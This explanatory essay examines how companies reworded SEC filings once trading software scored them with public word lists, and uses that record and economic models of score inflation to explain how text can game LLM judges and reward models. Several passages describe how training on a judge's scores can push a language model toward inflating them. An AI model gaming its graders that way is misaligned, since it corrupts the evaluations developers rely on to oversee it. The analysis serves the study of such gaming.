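# What company filings rewritten for machine readers teach about gaming LLM judges

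## How software came to read company filings, and language models to grade text

Machine scoring of text uses a rule or model, called a scorer, to turn a document into a number or a verdict. The scorer may be a list of gloomy words to count, a trained classifier, or a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) instructed to grade the document. Investment firms have run scorers on company reports since the 2000s and trade on the results. AI developers now use language models to grade the output of other language models, and they train on the grades.

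In both cases the writer, whether a company, a person or a model, benefits from a high score. Companies that expected software to be among their readers changed their wording, and economists have traced the change through hundreds of thousands of filings. Language models have been grading text for only a few years, while the corporate record starts in 2003, so it is useful for studying what happens when writers adapt to a scorer.

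### The filings and the archive

Most companies publicly traded in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. They also file a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of the fiscal year. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, describes the 10-K's sections in their fixed order, including those on the business, its risks and pending lawsuits. Item 7 is Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), where managers explain the year's results in their own words. Item 8 contains the financial statements, the tables of income, assets and cash, which an independent accountant audits.

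Quarterly filing may become optional. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead of the 10-Qs, as Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer explain in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). It was still a proposal on November 24, when four Wharton professors criticized it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

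The law forbids materially false or misleading statements anywhere in a filing, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its accuracy. The SEC does not vouch for filings, though its staff must review each company's financial statements at least once every three years. The audit is the strictest of these checks. It is an example of a verifier, which is a check on content that does not depend on how the text sounds. Software test suites and programs that check mathematical proofs are also verifiers. An auditor can refuse to sign off on a wrong inventory figure, but managers mostly decide whether the MD&A describes a bad quarter as a decline or as a softer period.

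Managers have reasons to care how readers receive their company's reports. A higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money, and it increases the value of the shares and options that executives commonly receive as pay. Lenders, suppliers and customers form impressions from the reports too. Most large companies also hold a quarterly earnings call, where executives present the results and take questions from analysts and large investors. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the first large study of how companies write and speak for software, reports that some investors have run voice-analysis software on these calls since about 2008. Software can therefore score a manager's tone of voice as well as the words.

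Every 10-K and 10-Q goes into EDGAR, the SEC's online archive, which has been open to the public since 1994. In 2020, Cao and colleagues reported that it held 11 million filings from more than 600,000 reporting entities. The typical 10-K also became about five times longer between 2005 and 2017. No team of analysts can read all of that. The SEC has also pushed companies to make their reports readable by software, phasing in a rule between 2009 and 2011 that requires them to tag their financial statements in a standard data format.

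### Scoring a filing by counting words

The simplest way to score the mood of a document is to count. A researcher takes a list of negative words, strips the tables and formatting out of the filing, and computes

negative score = 100 × (number of listed words) ÷ (number of all words).

The results then depend on the word list. For years, finance researchers used one from psychology, the negative category of the Harvard General Inquirer dictionary, which sorts English words into 77 categories for general use. Two invented ten-word sentences show what goes wrong: "Our tax liability and our shipping cost matched the budget." and "After the restatement, revenue declined and the restructuring began late."

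Any investor would worry about the second company, but its sentence scores 0 because none of its words are on the Harvard list. The dull sentence scores 30 because the list includes "tax", "liability" and "cost". A liability is a drawback in everyday English, but in accounting it is an amount owed, and every balance sheet has some. Loughran and McDonald (2009), in *When is a Liability not a Liability?*, examined 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008 and found that almost three-fourths of the words the Harvard list counts as negative are not normally negative in finance. A 10-K's Harvard score therefore largely measures how much the company writes about its taxes and debts.

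Loughran and McDonald drew up a replacement list from the language of the filings, and the *Journal of Finance* published it in 2011. On this LM list, "restatement", "declined", "restructuring" and "late" are negative, while the three accounting words are not. The first sentence now scores 0 and the second 40. The paper also included five other lists, which cover positive words, litigation ("claimant", "tort"), uncertainty ("approximate", "contingency"), strong modal words, which express high confidence ("always"), and weak modal words, which express low confidence ("possibly").

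The LM list suits its subject better but is just as mechanical. It scores "We expect no restatement" as negative because of the word "restatement". The list is also public. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) offers the lists free for academic research, with commercial licenses on request, and has added a seventh category for words about financial constraints. Cao and colleagues counted 10 citations of the paper before 2011, 243 by 2013 and 2,716 by January 2021. They also cite industry reports that use the lists.

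Real filings score far lower than the invented sentences. In the sample that Cao and colleagues assembled, the average filing had about 4 Harvard-negative words and 1.63 LM-negative words per 100. The middle half of filings had LM scores between 1.19 and 1.98. To judge whether a change in such a score is large, researchers compare it with the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. If LM scores followed a bell curve, in which about two-thirds of values fall within one standard deviation of the average, that range would imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. A drop of 0.1, or one word in a thousand, would then be about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice in a single report but quite visible across a hundred thousand of them.

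### The growth of machine downloads

EDGAR's server logs record which internet address requested which file, and Cao and colleagues used them to estimate how much of the readership was software. They classed a request as a machine download if the logs attributed it to a web crawler, or if it came from an address that fetched filings from more than 50 companies that day. They counted the requests for each filing in the seven days after it appeared. By this measure, machine downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78% over the same period and reached 92% in the first half of 2017.

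The cut-off of 50 companies is a judgment call. The percentages imply that downloads below the cut-off also grew, from a little over half a million to about 47 million. People alone are unlikely to account for an eighty-fold increase, so many programs probably fell below the cut-off too. Loughran and McDonald use a looser rule that counts any address with more than 50 requests a day as a machine, which classifies almost all recent downloads as machine-made. Cao and colleagues preferred the stricter rule because it leaves some variation to study, and they report similar results with either.

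A program can also download a million files and analyze none of them, so Cao and colleagues call their measure an upper bound on machine readership as well as a proxy for it. They offer some evidence that the proxy is fair. When they matched the busiest addresses to institutional investors, five of the top ten were well-known quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies, Two Sigma and D.E. Shaw. Trading speed is further evidence, because people do not read a 10-K in seconds. For each filing, they estimated expected machine downloads from the machine downloads of the company's filings over roughly the previous year. When that estimate was one standard deviation higher, the first trade that would prove profitable within fifteen minutes came 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

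The series is hard to extend to the present. According to the SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), logs exist for January 2003 to June 2017 and for May 2020 to June 2025, but logs for the period between are no longer available, and the newer set does not hold the same information as the older one. The kind of software reading filings has plainly changed. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes investors who ask ChatGPT, Claude or specialized financial tools about filings and get answers with citations.

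### Separating a response from a trend

Companies with many machine downloads could have used fewer LM-negative words after 2011 because the economy was recovering from the financial crisis and they had less bad news to report. A drop in those words alone would therefore not show that the companies were writing for software.

Economists deal with this by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change over the same period in another group that was less exposed to the cause. In an invented example, companies with many machine downloads go from 1.70 negative words per 100 before 2011 to 1.50 after, a fall of 0.20. Companies with few go from 1.65 to 1.60, a fall of 0.05. The second fall is an estimate of what would have happened to everyone anyway, and subtracting it from the first leaves 0.15 as the effect of having software among the readers after the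 new list came out.

The subtraction isolates the event's effect only if both groups would have moved in parallel without it. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel in the years before the event. If they were already diverging, the estimate wrongly includes that earlier trend in the event's effect. The estimate can also be wrong if something else happened at the same time and affected one group more than the other, which data from earlier years can't rule out.

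### Language models as graders

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare texts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the text or texts being judged, C is the context (instructions, grading criteria and perhaps a few worked examples), and R is the result. The judge can give one text an absolute grade (such as 7 out of 10), pick the better of two, or rank several. Some developers train a model specifically for judging, but a general-purpose model also works because the criteria are in the prompt. Ordinary code extracts the grade from the reply and may average several runs to reduce randomness. The usual test of a judge is how often it agrees with human graders.

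Judges have spread because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic methods, such as matching an answer key, fail on open-ended writing. Al Masoud and colleagues report that developers now use them for benchmarks, reinforcement learning and AI-assisted review, among other things. On benchmarks, judges grade essays or chat replies that have no single right answer. They also remove noisy or mislabeled examples from data sets and monitor the actions of AI agents. In healthcare, they assess clinical notes and answers to medical questions.

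A reward model does a related job without written criteria. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which one they prefer, and train a network to give the preferred answer a higher number. In the standard formulation, if r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two answers, the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two texts get equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and a text that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The scores depend on patterns the network learned from people's choices, which nobody can read directly as they can a prompt or a word list.

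Either kind of scorer can train another model through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored highly. In one common version, the model in training might write four answers to a question and receive scores of 9, 6, 5 and 4. The average is 6, so the answers differ from it by +3, 0, −1 and −2. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the first answer more probable and text like the last two less probable, in proportion to those differences. It repeats this process with new questions many thousands of times. Developers can also use a judge indirectly, by having it choose between paired answers in place of people and training a reward model on its choices. For code and formal mathematics, a verifier can replace the grade with a pass-or-fail check.

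In this loop, the training algorithm receives only the number. Any explanation the judge writes, such as why the first answer was well reasoned, has no effect unless someone has built a way to use it.

### What the two cases share

An investor who scores a 10-K and a developer who grades a chatbot both want to measure a quality, q, that they cannot observe directly, such as a company's prospects or the soundness of an answer. They use a scorer to turn a text, t, written by the company or the chatbot, into a number, s(t). A higher score benefits the company by improving its reception in the market. For a model in training, the score determines how its parameters are updated, making high-scoring text more likely. This works like an incentive whether or not the model has anything like a motive.

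The score s(t) is useful to the extent that it varies with q, and people who build scorers check this on existing texts. Loughran and McDonald checked their lists on filings from 1994 to 2008. The managers who wrote them could not have consulted the lists, which the two first posted in January 2009.

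## Why writers change a text when they know how it is scored

Once Loughran and McDonald had posted their word lists, managers could look up which words would hurt a filing's score. They could then improve the score by reporting the same news with fewer of those words, even though nothing about the company had improved. Economists describe this situation with a small model, and much of the later theory builds on it.

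### How far a writer inflates a score

Let q again be the true quality that the reader wants to measure, and let m be the inflation, meaning the points a writer adds by rewording alone. The reader sees only the score, q + m. The more heavily the reader relies on the score, the more the writer gains from each point, and the weight w stands for that gain. The last symbol, c, measures how expensive inflation is for this particular writer, who chooses m to maximize

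payoff = w(q + m) − cm²/2.

The first part is the reward and the second is the cost. Since the cost grows with the square of m, early changes are cheap and later ones increasingly expensive. A manager risks little by calling a decline a softer period, but one who leaves out a lawsuit may face another for doing so. One more point of inflation always brings in w, while its cost, cm, rises with the inflation already there. The writer stops where the two are equal, which gives

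m = w/c.

In this result, the amount of inflation does not depend on quality. Writers with good or bad news inflate by the same amount if doing so has the same reward and the same drawbacks for them.

Now suppose that writer A has lower quality than writer B but can inflate far more cheaply.

| Writer | Quality q | Cost c | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
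| B | 2.5 | 4 | 2.75 | 2.625 |

At w = 1, A adds a full point and B adds a quarter of a point, so A ranks first despite being the worse writer. At w = 1/2, the reader relies on the score half as much, so both writers inflate it half as much and B ranks first again. A overtakes B when w rises above 2/3.

If both writers had a cost of 1, each would add one point at w = 1, and they would score 3.0 and 3.5. A reader who knew this could subtract one point from each score and recover the true qualities. The reader could also correct for unequal costs if they were visible. The damage therefore comes from cost differences that the reader cannot see. A score of 3.0 could belong to A, or to a writer with B's costs and a quality of 2.75.

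Even in the harmless case, both writers spend effort on inflation that fools nobody. Neither can stop alone, because if A wrote honestly and scored 2.0, the reader would still subtract a point and conclude that A's quality was 1.0. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2003) describes the same problem in a more general setting. The waste can be large. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates that when N candidates compete for a single prize by sending costly signals, they use up (N − 1)/N of the surplus, which is three quarters with four candidates.

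*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), an earlier article by the same two economists, covers the case with hidden cost differences. It distinguishes a person's natural action, which is what the person would do if nobody were judging, from gaming ability, which corresponds to 1/c here. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. They also find that showing the action to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. By that logic, each new fund that scores filings with a word list gives companies another reason to avoid the listed words, which can make the scores less informative for the funds already using the list.

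### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The reversal of A and B is a small example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that any regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, from Unintended Consequences, credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) points out that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The link between LM-negative words and bad news before 2009 may well have been genuine in this sense.

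In 1976, Robert Lucas gave a reason for such breakdowns. In the passage that Marcellino and Salmon quote, he argued that people choose their behavior in light of the policy they face, so changing the policy also changes the relationships economists estimated under the old one. The standard example is the old correlation between unemployment and rising prices, which some economists wrongly thought governments could use to trade one for the other. In the inflation model, data that a reader collects before anyone is rewarded for the score have w = 0 and therefore m = 0. Score and quality match perfectly in those data, but they stop matching when the reader starts to act on the score.

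"Collapse" is too strong for the example, though, since the score still ranks A and B correctly at w = 0.5. Goodhart's law is also broader than the model. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term for several distinct ways in which optimizing a metric can go so far that further optimization is useless or harmful. Researchers have since measured this pattern, called overoptimization, in language models trained against reward models.

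### Why a reader should underweight what is easy to inflate

A reader who expects inflated scores can rely on them less. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how much less for a reader who estimates quality by multiplying the score by a weight and adding a constant. The weight also acts as the writers' incentive, w. In their numerical example, quality and gaming ability are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1.

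A naive reader looks at texts from before the scoring began, sees that score and quality match, and sets the weight on the score at 1. Writers then inflate their scores. Even after the reader subtracts the average inflation, the average squared error is 1, no better than ignoring the scores and assuming every text is of average quality. If the reader re-estimates the weight on the new texts, it drops to 0.5. Writers then have less reason to inflate, so the next round of scores is more reliable and the estimate rises to 0.8. The swings get smaller with each round until the weight settles at about 0.68, where re-estimating no longer changes it, and the error has fallen to about 0.32.

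The reader can do slightly better by lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59, which brings the error to about 0.29. A weight of 0.68 already fits the data as well as possible, so a small cut barely worsens the fit but immediately reduces inflation. In this example, most of the benefit comes from re-estimating the weight rather than from the further cut. Frankel and Kartik show that the further cut can matter far more when the best gamers have the lowest quality, as might happen on a shopping site where the sellers who buy fake reviews also sell worse products.

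The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once writers have adjusted to a weight of 0.59, re-estimating it from their texts would give 0.74, and a reader who adopted that estimate would set off the inflation again. Frankel and Kartik argue that in a competitive market, a bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to its rivals, so they expect such markets to end up at the worse, self-consistent weight. Hedge funds reading 10-Ks are in much the same position. An AI developer that trains a model on its own judge's scores can set the weight without that competition.

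By the same reasoning, a reader with several measures should favor those that are hard to manipulate. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of a consumer who spreads spending over several credit cards. This lowers the share of available credit in use, which raises the consumer's credit score without making default less likely. Frankel and Kartik suggest giving relatively more weight to the length of the credit history where it is harder to manipulate. Bjorkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a related rule in a field experiment.

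### Pass marks and who pays for them

Many scorers make a yes-or-no decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change their own features at a cost. The paper's opening example is the number of books in the parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If a school admitted children on that basis, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

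A Contestant makes a change only if it would otherwise fail and the easiest way to pass takes less effort than passing is worth, so most of the gaming happens just below the pass mark. Suppose passing is worth 2 units of effort, each point of inflation takes 1 unit, and the Jury wants to accept everyone with a quality above 5. If the Jury sets the pass mark at 5, everyone above 3 will get in. If it sets the mark at 7, only those above 5 will get in, and the Jury makes no mistakes.

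The people between 5 and 7 deserve to pass, but under the higher mark they have to game the rule to do so. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define a rule's social burden as the average effort deserving people need to pass. They prove, for a broad class of ways to measure that effort, that a rule which gains accuracy by anticipating gaming always increases this burden. The burden can fall hardest on groups that find changes harder to make, and the gap between groups widens as the rule gets more accurate. They therefore recommend weighing accuracy against social burden, which would often put the pass mark between 5 and 7.

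Finding the best rule can also be difficult. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change is the value of the end point minus the value of the starting point, as with the price of fifty more books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows a similar obstacle to finding even a locally optimal rule. In practice, a rough answer may be good enough. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even though they used deliberately inaccurate estimates of the spammers' costs and there was little gaming.

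### When a scorer rewards improvement

The changes described so far have all been gaming, meaning they raise the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. A writer can also raise the score by improving that quality. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scorer can get people to improve rather than game.

Their example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Each hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. Each hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark alone, and each hour of copying homework answers adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. If the teacher grades only the test, the student gains more by cheating than by studying. If the teacher counts both marks equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points to the total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds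 3. The student then does best by studying, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either mark alone.

The general test is whether tricks could earn the student the same marks as honest work in less time. Matching one hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so studying is faster. If studying added only 1 point to each mark, the tricks would take 40 minutes in all, and no grading scheme that rewards better marks could induce the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a scheme can induce the honest work exactly when tricks can't match it in less time. They also prove that if any such scheme brings about the desired effort, a simple weighted sum does too, so a more complicated formula has no advantage.

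A scorer can make real quality more attractive relative to tricks by adding a measure that quality raises and the existing tricks do not. For example, a restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in at its address, but better food brings in both reviews and visitors. A review site that counts both therefore gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food instead of faking one or the other.

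### Words that cost nothing

In the inflation model, the cost c keeps a score meaningful. As c approaches zero, w/c grows without limit. Economists call communication without any direct cost cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of it. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both.

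In *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for MIT students, Wolitzky (2024) explains that such a game always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages have nothing to do with the facts, the receiver ignores them, and neither can gain by changing course alone. If an investor only has to decide whether to buy, and the manager wants a purchase whatever the truth is, there is no informative equilibrium, because the investor has no reason to believe a message that the manager would have sent in any case.

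Some information can get through if the two sides want partly the same thing. Suppose the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.1 too high. Exact reports are not credible, because the sender would shade them upward. By the formula in Wolitzky's lecture, the most the sender can credibly convey is whether the truth lies above or below 0.3. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4. The two messages lead to estimates of 0.15 and 0.65, which are both 0.25 away from 0.4, so senders on either side of 0.3 have no reason to switch messages. With a smaller bias the sender could report in finer steps, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the sender could not credibly convey anything.

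Company filings fall between cheap talk and enforced honesty, because managers face penalties for false statements but have considerable freedom over tone. Kartik models this middle ground by adding a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's game. Messages are close to the truth when the penalty is very large, but when it is very small, language becomes extremely inflated and many different senders use the same top messages. Some bunching at the top remains whatever the penalty, because senders near the top of the scale have no room left to exaggerate. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 has the same limit, and it can't rank inflated texts that all score 10.

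### A model of companies writing for trading software

Cao and colleagues adapted these ideas to the stock market. In their model, software extracts a signal from a company's filing:

signal = true value + tone + noise.

The company can raise its average tone above zero, the neutral level. It can also reduce the noise by making the filing easier for software to parse. A machine trader buys or sells on the signal, while other traders place orders at random. The dealer who sets the price sees only the total of these orders and must break even on average. The company's payoff is k times the share price, minus c₁ times the square of the tone, minus c₂ times the square of the reduction in noise. k is how much managers benefit from a higher price, c₁ reflects the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and c₂ is the cost of the technology.

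The first two terms work like the reward and the cost in the inflation model. Cao and colleagues' formulas imply that one unit of positive tone raises the expected price by half a unit if software can read the filing perfectly, but by only a quarter if the noise varies as much as the true value does. Readability makes tone more effective because a trader with a clearer signal places larger orders. They conclude that companies will adopt a more positive tone and a more readable format, and will do less of each when it costs more. In an extended version with many traders, a large share of them machines, companies do more of both as the number of machine traders grows. The model also implies that companies use a less positive tone when they fear lawsuits and a more positive one when they need to raise money, and researchers can look for both effects in filings.

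The average price rises only if the traders and the dealer do not fully correct for tone, an assumption Cao and colleagues state in a footnote. They consider it reasonable for a single round of trading, but expect that software could correct for tone over a longer period. Even if traders did correct for it fully, companies would still avoid negative words, because a neutral filing would look like bad news, just as an honest score made A look worse than it was. A change in wording after 2011 would therefore show that companies were responding to software, but not that they had fooled anyone.

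### Where the assumptions fail

The inflation model assumes that writers know the scoring rule. Cao and colleagues recount that Luke Ellis, the chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, had himself coached to avoid words that trading software might pick up, but he was unusually well placed to know about such words. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers people who misunderstand the rule, or cannot see it because it is proprietary or too complex. They may inflate less, or work on the wrong features.

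Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan both doubt that keeping the scoring rule secret is a robust solution, since outsiders can learn a good deal about a rule by watching its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works. In the inflation model, those insiders have a low c and everyone else has a high one, which is the hidden inequality that put A ahead of B.

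The theory also assumes that each writer can find the best response, and Milli and colleagues concede that people rarely do. Managers may copy a competitor's phrasing or leave last year's text unchanged. Inflation is then smaller than w/c on average but also less predictable, which makes it harder to subtract. Training on the scores can still push a language model's writing toward the best response, even though the model doesn't calculate that response and needs no information about the scoring rule.

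The last assumption is that q stays the same while the writer works on the score. It fails if writers improve, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom, or if polishing the text takes time away from the substance. Gaming ability may also be part of what the reader wants to know. *Stakes and Signals* examines a standardized test in Brazil that similar students took either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an admission exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the admission exam, consistent with wealthy families paying for preparation, yet scores on it predicted college results better than scores on the low-stakes assessment did. In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, underweighting the score stops being worthwhile once gaming ability accounts for more than about 38% of the weight in what the reader is trying to predict. A company that takes care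 over how software reads its filings may also be well run in other respects, in which case its inflated score would contain some real information.

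## What companies changed in their filings and earnings calls

If companies adapt their writing to software, those whose filings are read most by software should adapt the most. Companies should also start avoiding particular words only once they can find out which words lower their scores. Cao and colleagues (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2023) tested both predictions on filings from 2004 to 2016, then looked for a similar effect in executives' voices. Their June 2022 draft describes the tests in full.

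### Measuring the software audience

Cao and colleagues collected 438,752 10-Ks and 10-Qs and matched 359,819 of them to databases of share prices and company accounts. The main sample has only 324,607 filings, about a quarter of them 10-Ks, because some measures require a year of earlier data. The test of wording before and after 2011 uses about 158,500 filings, since it excludes those from 2011 and requires complete data on each company. The researchers preferred filings to investor presentations because anyone can read a filing, whereas managers can choose whom they invite to a presentation.

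Machine downloads are mostly requests from addresses that fetch more than 50 companies' filings in a day. For each new filing, Cao and colleagues took the natural logarithm of the average number of machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. Those downloads all came before the new filing, so its wording can't have attracted them. One standard deviation of this measure is 1.763. Because the measure is logarithmic, an increase of that size corresponds to about six times as many machine downloads (e^1.763 ≈ 5.8).

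In 2016, Campbell Soup, Tyson Foods and Cisco had some of the highest numbers of machine downloads, according to slides that Cao and colleagues presented in 2020. Georgia Power, QVC and Allstate Life Insurance, all subsidiaries of larger groups, had some of the lowest. Apple, Alphabet and Facebook had unusually low shares of machine downloads, presumably because so many people open their filings too.

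Downloads are only an indirect sign of who reads a filing, so Cao and colleagues built two other measures. AI Ownership is the percentage of a company's shares held by investment firms that advertised AI-related jobs in the previous five years. AI Talent Supply is the average percentage of working-age people with an information technology degree in the states where the company's investors have their headquarters, weighted by how much of the company each investor owns.

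The second measure helps address the possibility that the filings explain the ownership, since investors who use AI might prefer companies whose filings are already easy to process. Most investors chose their headquarters before the AI era, and the companies they invest in had no part in the choice. This only partly solves the problem, because investors still decide which companies to own, and those based in states with many programmers may favor a different kind of company.

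The job and degree data begin in 2011. They can help test formatting and later changes in wording, but comparing wording before and after 2011 requires the download data.

### Fewer listed words after 2011

Unlike the LM list, the Harvard list had been available for years before 2011. If companies were writing for software that used the new list, those with large software audiences should have cut LM-negative words after 2011, with no matching cut in Harvard-negative words. For each list, Cao and colleagues estimated

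negative score = a × D + b × D × Post + other factors,

where D is the logarithm of expected machine downloads, and Post is 0 for filings up to 2010 and 1 for filings from 2012 on. The other factors include the company's size, profitability, debt, sales growth, recent share price performance and non-machine downloads, along with the year. The coefficient a is the relationship between software readership and negative words before 2011, and b is the change in that relationship afterwards. This is a difference-in-differences estimate that uses the whole range of companies instead of two groups.

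For the LM list, b was −0.062 in comparisons of companies within an industry and −0.050 in comparisons of each company with itself over time. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads (1.763) is therefore associated with 0.11 or 0.09 fewer LM-negative words per 100, against an average of 1.63. For a 40,000-word filing, which would average about 650 such words, the estimates imply 35 to 44 fewer, a drop of 5% to 7%.

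One standard deviation is larger than the typical difference between similar companies, though. Machine downloads grew so fast that much of the variation in D is between early and late years, while the regression compares companies within the same year. The appendix to the 2022 draft shows that the year, the industry and the company's characteristics together account for about 93% of the variation. The remaining variation has a standard deviation roughly a quarter as large. Among otherwise similar companies, a D higher by that smaller amount is associated with about 9 to 12 fewer negative words in a 40,000-word filing.

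Cao and colleagues ran the same regression on Loughran and McDonald's lists of litigious, uncertain and modal words. The table converts all the results to a 40,000-word filing, using the full standard deviation.

| Word list | Average number of words | Change after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| LM negative | 650 | 35 to 44 fewer |
| LM litigious | 386 | about 40 fewer |
| LM uncertainty | 570 | 11 to 15 fewer |
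| LM weak modal | 208 | 20 to 24 fewer |
| LM strong modal | 118 | 5 to 6 fewer |
| Harvard negative | 1,615 | 7 to 20 more |

All the drops are statistically significant, and litigious and weak modal words fell the most relative to their averages, by about a tenth. Cao and colleagues had expected managers to avoid all of these categories, because Loughran and McDonald had linked them to weaker share price reactions or to later trouble such as lawsuits. On that reasoning, managers should avoid sounding either too sure or too unsure, which would explain why both "always" and "possibly" became rarer. But companies with large software audiences already used fewer weak modal words before 2011, and that earlier gap was more than half the size of the later change, so the published list was not the only cause.

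Harvard-negative words became slightly more common, but the increase is statistically significant only when each company is compared with itself over time. In their 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues interpret the increase as substitution and write that managers used LM-negative words in place of Harvard synonyms. Their results suggest the reverse, that Harvard-negative words replaced LM-negative ones, but even that is a guess. The Harvard list includes words such as "cost" and "liability", and a company that writes more about its costs and debts will use more of them without replacing anything. Cao and colleagues only counted words. To show substitution, someone would have to follow individual sentences from one year's filing to the next.

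Cao and colleagues looked for words that companies had dropped by comparing average frequencies in 2004–2010 with those in 2012–2016, using only words on the LM list but not the Harvard list. "Restructuring" fell the most, by 0.35 appearances per filing, followed by "termination", "restatement", "declined", "correction", "misstatement", "terminated", "late", "alleged" and "omitted". In slides they presented in September 2022, "correction" had the largest percentage drop, at 38%, while "restatement" fell by about a third and "declined" by about a fifth. The percentage ranking in the draft starts with "restatement" and leaves out "correction".

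These frequencies cover all the filings, not only those with large software audiences. A company with nothing to restate will rarely write "restatement", so the ranking alone is weak evidence that companies were writing for software. The ten largest drops add up to only about two appearances per filing. If companies with large software audiences cut dozens of negative words, they must have spread most of the cuts over the rest of the list, which has about 2,300 entries.

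### Companies with more to gain or lose

In theory, companies should respond more when they need to raise money and less when they fear lawsuits. Cao and colleagues measured the need for money by how much more a company raised from shareholders and lenders than it had the year before, relative to its assets. They then compared how the gap between the LM and Harvard scores responded to machine downloads in the top quarter of companies and in the rest. After 2011, the response was about a third stronger in the top quarter (−0.102) than in the rest (−0.075).

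The response was about 40% weaker among companies in the top 25% for lawsuit risk (−0.054, compared with −0.090 for the rest). Lawsuit risk here is an estimate of how likely companies in each industry are to be sued.

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but neither is conclusive. Cao and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in that direction. In those tests, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time for financing and 3% for litigation. The usual two-sided test would roughly double those figures. The differences could also have other explanations. Companies that raise a lot of money often have good prospects, so they may have had less bad news to report. Companies in industries with many lawsuits have more lawsuits to describe, so they have less freedom to drop the words for them.

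### Formatting for software

A program has to find the numbers in a filing before anyone can trade on them. As NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* explains, poor formatting can prevent a program from even recognizing that a table is a table. Cao and colleagues scored this with five measures that the accounting researchers Allee, DeAngelis and Moon had developed:

- how easily a program can separate the tables from the text
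- how easily it can extract numbers from the text
- how easily it can identify the parts of a table, such as headings and columns
- whether the filing contains all the needed information without relying on external exhibits
- what proportion of its characters belong to ASCII, the basic character set that nearly all software can read

They put the measures on a common scale and averaged them into a single readability score.

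The April 2022 version of the paper by Cao and colleagues compares two filings that look much alike to a person reading them in a web browser. A 10-K that the restaurant company Applebee's filed in 2005 scored almost two standard deviations below average. Its first table was not tagged as a table, and the filing referred readers to more than ten separate exhibits. Bank of Hawaii's 2012 filing scored more than two standard deviations above average. It had a tag for every table, row and cell, and only a handful of exhibits.

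Companies with one standard deviation more machine downloads had readability scores 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Non-machine downloads had no relationship with the overall score, which suggests that filings didn't become more readable simply because popular companies take more care. All five measures of readability rose with machine downloads, most strongly the use of standard characters and the inclusion of information in the filing itself. The two alternative measures of readership also predicted higher readability, but the effects were smaller, at 0.04 standard deviations for AI Ownership and 0.12 for AI Talent Supply.

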